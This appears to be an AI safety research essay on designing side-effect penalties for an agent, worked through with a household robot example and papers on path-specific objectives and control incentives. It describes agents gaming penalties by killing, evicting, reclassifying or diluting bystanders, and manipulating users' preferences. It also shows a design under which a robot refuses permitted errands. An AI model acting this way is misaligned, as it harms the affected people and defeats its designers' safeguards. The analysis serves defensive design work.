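Being more cautious doesn't settle whom to favour. Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* finds that aversion to the worst outcomes favours numerous animals with a low probability of sentience even more than expected value does, while aversion to having no effect favours animals whose sentience is more certain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar point with a runaway trolley that will kill either a neighbour or ten million ants, where either choice could be called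 cautious.

Kate Bainbridge spent months on a breathing tube without sedation because her doctors wrongly assumed that she wasn't conscious. We can see the mistake without a special principle of caution, because even a small chance that she was conscious, multiplied by how much she would then suffer, outweighed the drawbacks of sedating her. Limiting a penalty to beings with proven consciousness would repeat that mistake. It would also give an AI agent a reason not to find out whether a being is conscious, as with the sleeper in the next room.

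Another weakness of weighting is that the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a digital mind's loss matters either ten times as much as a human's or a tenth as much, with equal chance. Measured in human losses, its expected weight is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05. Measured in digital losses, the human's expected weight is also 5.05, so each appears to matter about five times as much as the other. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* explains that using larger numbers for one possibility has much the same effect as making it more probable. A designer who measures everything in human losses gets consistent penalties, but gives the most influence to the hypothesis on which digital minds matter most.

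## Which designs reduce the incentives, and where do they fail?

A penalty on average loss over everyone currently on the list rewards all four moves. After the shortcut the penalty is 2, and the robot can lower it by bringing in lodgers, killing A, changing her entry to "guest" or splitting her record between two accounts. Most proposed designs address one or two of these moves, so a designer needs to combine several.

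### Fixing the list

The simplest change is to fix the denominator, so that adding lodgers or empty accounts no longer dilutes the penalty. But the sum still includes only those on the current list, so removing A from it still brings the penalty to 0.

Fixing the list itself, as Hibbard does, solves that problem. Before the robot chooses, the software writes down A, B, C and D, then scores every plan by what happens to those four. Changing A's entry afterwards has no effect. But the list has to name people, not accounts. If it names A's account and the robot moves half her loss to a new account, only the remaining 4 counts, and the penalty falls to 4 ÷ 4 = 1. That is lower than the 1.6 the robot could reach by splitting her record under the current-list average.

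A fixed list leaves out babies and anyone else who arrives later. If the list is updated once a year, someone who moves in on a random date waits six months on average before harm to her counts. Monthly updates cut the average wait to about two weeks, but they again give the robot a reason to get rid of people. Suppose the robot's noise harms a resident by 1 unit a month for eight months. A yearly list counts all 8 units, but with monthly updates the robot can drive her out before the first update, so that only 1 unit counts.

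Rare updates have their own weakness if the software also resets the denominator. The robot can fill the house with guests on the night of the update, which keeps its penalties small for the next year.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a similar dilemma about people's preferences. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. This is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Scoring by his initial preferences removes that incentive, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is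 so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal choice in many settings.

Membership is easier to handle than preferences in one respect, because the software can add people to a list without dropping anyone. It could count newcomers as soon as they arrive, keep everyone who was there before, and add up their losses. That protects late arrivals without making anyone else's losses count for less. The robot would still have a reason to turn lodgers away, as with any sum of losses, because each new lodger can add to the total.

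### Absent members and gains

With a fixed list, the software still needs a number for A if she dies. Under baseline prospects, killing her scores 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, more than the 2 for injuring her. This can fail if the robot supplies the forecast, because it can predict that A was about to fall ill and would have had a welfare of only 2. Killing her then scores 0.5. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar danger in their own design, where faults in training could lead to "wishful thinking" by producing a convenient but inaccurate model of the world. It is safer to take the forecast from a separate model, run before the robot proposes anything.

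Giving no credit for gains stops happy newcomers from making up for A's loss, but only if the software evaluates each person's welfare separately. The no-credit rule in *Be Considerate* compares value functions, and one function may represent several people. Suppose a single function adds up the welfare of the whole household. The shortcut lowers the total from 40 to 32, and a lodger with a welfare of 8 brings it back to 40, so the total no longer reflects the loss. In the 2021 version, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the agent's best plan might still be to cause harm and do "just enough good" to counterbalance it.

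Gains can cancel losses even within one person's value function, as in A's gamble between gaining 8 and losing 8. To count that risk, a designer has to take the lower value in each possible outcome before averaging.

### Charging for changes in membership

The designer could also add a separate penalty, say 3, for each person who joins or leaves the list compared with the baseline. In the house example, this discourages all four moves. Killing A scores 3 instead of 0, and each lodger adds 3 while reducing the rest of the penalty by at most 0.4.

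The penalty has to depend on who is on the list, not just the number of people, because otherwise the robot could evict A and rent her room to someone else without being penalized. But a penalty that depends on who is on the list would count the renovation that led the couple to have E instead of D as two changes, and over a long enough period almost any action changes who is born.

The larger problem is that the charge does not depend on why someone joins or leaves. Suppose C's heart stops. If the baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing, C is dead in the baseline, and reviving her incurs a charge of 3. If the baseline is the starting state, reviving her incurs no charge, but respecting her refusal of treatment incurs a charge of 3, and so does every birth.

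The charge also gives the robot a stake in other people's decisions about children. Suppose a couple ask it to order contraceptives, which would lower the chance of a birth this year from 80% to 5%. The expected charge is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so if β is 1 and the errand is worth 1, the robot refuses. It would refuse to book a fertility clinic for the same reason. The charge disappears if the software assumes that the couple would manage without the robot, but that assumption is wrong for people who depend on its help.

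Exempting changes that people choose for themselves would help, but it would also give the agent a reason to manipulate their choices. The designer could also limit the penalty to the deaths and expulsions of people who already exist. This narrower penalty would add little to what baseline prospects already do, and it would work less well because it treats losing a day the same as losing fifty years. I would rank this design last as a general safeguard.

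### Cutting the path to the list

A charge makes the robot care about membership. The alternative is to make membership useless to it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to check whether a design achieves this. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its score, and nodes for whatever lies between them, with arrows from causes to effects. For the robot, the main chains of arrows are:

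- action → progress on the task → score
- action → each person's welfare → losses → score
- action → who lives in the house → membership list → score
- action → household records → membership list → score

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its score depends on how its action affects that variable, with the action's other effects held fixed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. A design must keep the chain through welfare, which discourages harm, and should cut the two chains through the membership list.

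Having someone else keep the list, such as a municipal registrar, only addresses tampering with the list itself. The robot can no longer edit A's entry, and identity checks can keep out invented lodgers. But if the robot drives A out of the house, an honest registrar will still record that she has gone.

An agent's incentives depend on what it can influence as well as what would benefit it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but has no control incentive if it can't cause this. Likewise, a robot has no incentive to cause a registrar's mistake in its favour if nothing it does can make the mistake more likely.

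Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this analysis into a method of training. It is for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately, such as people's political beliefs. They did not apply it to membership, but for the robot it would work like this:

1. The software simulates a default, such as the robot standing idle, and notes who would be on the list at each later time.
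2. It predicts everyone's welfare under the plan the robot is considering.
3. It computes the penalty from the plan's welfare levels and the default's list.

Bringing in twelve lodgers or striking A off then leaves the penalty at 2, because neither changes the list from step 1.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default: freeze the current value, which again gives a fixed list; use a rule for how things normally change; or simulate a trusted policy. They consider simulation the most principled. It also avoids much of the drawback of a fixed list, because a baby due in March or a lodger who has already signed for June is counted from the day they would have arrived anyway.

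A simulated list also weakens the incentive to turn lodgers away. Suppose that, compared with a quiet room in the house, the robot's noise would leave the June lodger 12 a year worse off and her next-best room elsewhere would leave her 36 a year worse off. She is on the list whether or not she moves in, so turning her away raises her loss from 12 to 36. This works only if the software can estimate how she would fare elsewhere.

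In one test, Farquhar and colleagues placed an agent near a melting ice-cream cone. The agent earned 1 for taking the long way round and 10 for taking the short way, but a person was blocking the short way, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and took the short way. The path-specific agent was scored as if the person would stay on the path, so it gained nothing by pushing and went the long way.

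Two later papers extend the theory. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. *MONA* (2025) cuts the chains that run through later time steps by training the agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval at each step. This agent provably has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones. A robot trained this way would have no reason to invite lodgers on Monday to dilute Tuesday's penalty. It could still gain by striking A off in the same step as the harm, unless the overseer noticed.

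### What a missing path leaves open

If the software treats whether A is alive as part of membership, it will score every plan as though she were alive, and the robot would incur no penalty for killing her painlessly. The default should determine whether she is on the list, but her death must count in her welfare as the loss of her baseline prospects.

Cutting the path also doesn't stop the robot from using a change it did not seek. When Farquhar and colleagues gave their agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, then deliberately took the short way. They consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases, but it is dangerous with an average penalty. If twelve guests turn up uninvited, the next default list has sixteen names. With β at 4, the penalty for the shortcut falls from 8 to 2, so the robot takes the shortcut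 for a gain of 3. The designer therefore still needs a fixed denominator, so that extra names don't lower the penalty.

Even if the robot gains nothing by A's leaving, its ordinary noise may drive her out. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only where the protected part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it, and they admit that stability is hard to prove. The default list can also miss people who come only because of the robot. A lodger who answers the robot's own advertisement is not on the list when the robot decides to advertise, so it can plan work that will harm her without any penalty for that harm. The list includes her only in decisions made after she arrives.

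*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises a more technical objection. It describes a game company whose software matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive weapons, so that the new players overrate those weapons and buy them. To prevent this, the designer has the software predict purchases from each player's original opinion of the weapons. But a player who loses to someone with a mace also learns how to use a mace. In the data, that knowledge always accompanies the changed opinion, so the software can predict purchases from the knowledge instead and keeps manipulating players.

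The same could happen in the house if a learned model computes the penalty. If the number of beds in use has always matched the number of names on the list, the model may have learned to divide by beds in use instead of names. Freezing the list at four names then doesn't help, because the robot can still lower the penalty to 0.5 by filling sixteen beds. An explicit formula avoids this failure, though its loss estimates may still come from a learned model.

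The researchers who introduced the concept replied to the post, agreeing that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect without having a control incentive on it. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. I think the bed example supports him. The robot would fill the house because doing so lowers its penalty, but the designer's diagram would not show that path.

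The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. A sum of losses and an average of losses have the same diagram, although only the average rewards the robot for inviting unaffected people. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects, so the designer also needs a simulator or extra assumptions about how the world works.

### The nearest experiment

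No published experiment seems to let an AI agent under a side-effect penalty add, remove or reclassify bystanders. The closest is a simulated recommender system that Farquhar and colleagues borrowed from earlier work. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal, which made them more likely to appear again, and users grew more interested in the topics the system showed them. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best-performing systems replaced the worst.

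Without intervention, the recommender systems gradually attracted predictable users and made those users' tastes even more predictable. Three versions of the path-specific method slowed the change in tastes across 100 runs, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, which is another example of the stability problem.

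The system's choices affected which users appeared. But Farquhar and colleagues regarded building loyalty through good service as legitimate, so they left that path open, and the mix of users shifted about as much with the method as without it. The experiment therefore supports cutting a path in general, but it doesn't show how well this would work for membership.

### The designs compared

The table shows the penalty in the house when the robot takes the shortcut and then makes one of the four moves. The penalty is 2 if it makes no further move, so the robot gains from any move that brings the penalty below 2. The first row uses the average loss over the current list, with no credit for gains, and each later row changes only the feature in its label. The registrar's list links accounts to people. None of the designs protects the neighbours in the courtyard unless the list includes them from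 the start.

| Design | Add twelve lodgers | Kill A | Reclassify A as a guest | Split A's loss over two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for gains | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Fixed denominator of 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| List of accounts, fixed or from a simulated default | 2 | 0, 2 or 2.5, depending on how the software scores the dead | 2 | 1 |
| Baseline prospects for the dead | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.6 |
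| Charge of 3 for each change to the list | 36.5 | 3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| List kept by a registrar | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| List of people from a simulated default, with a fixed denominator and baseline prospects | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
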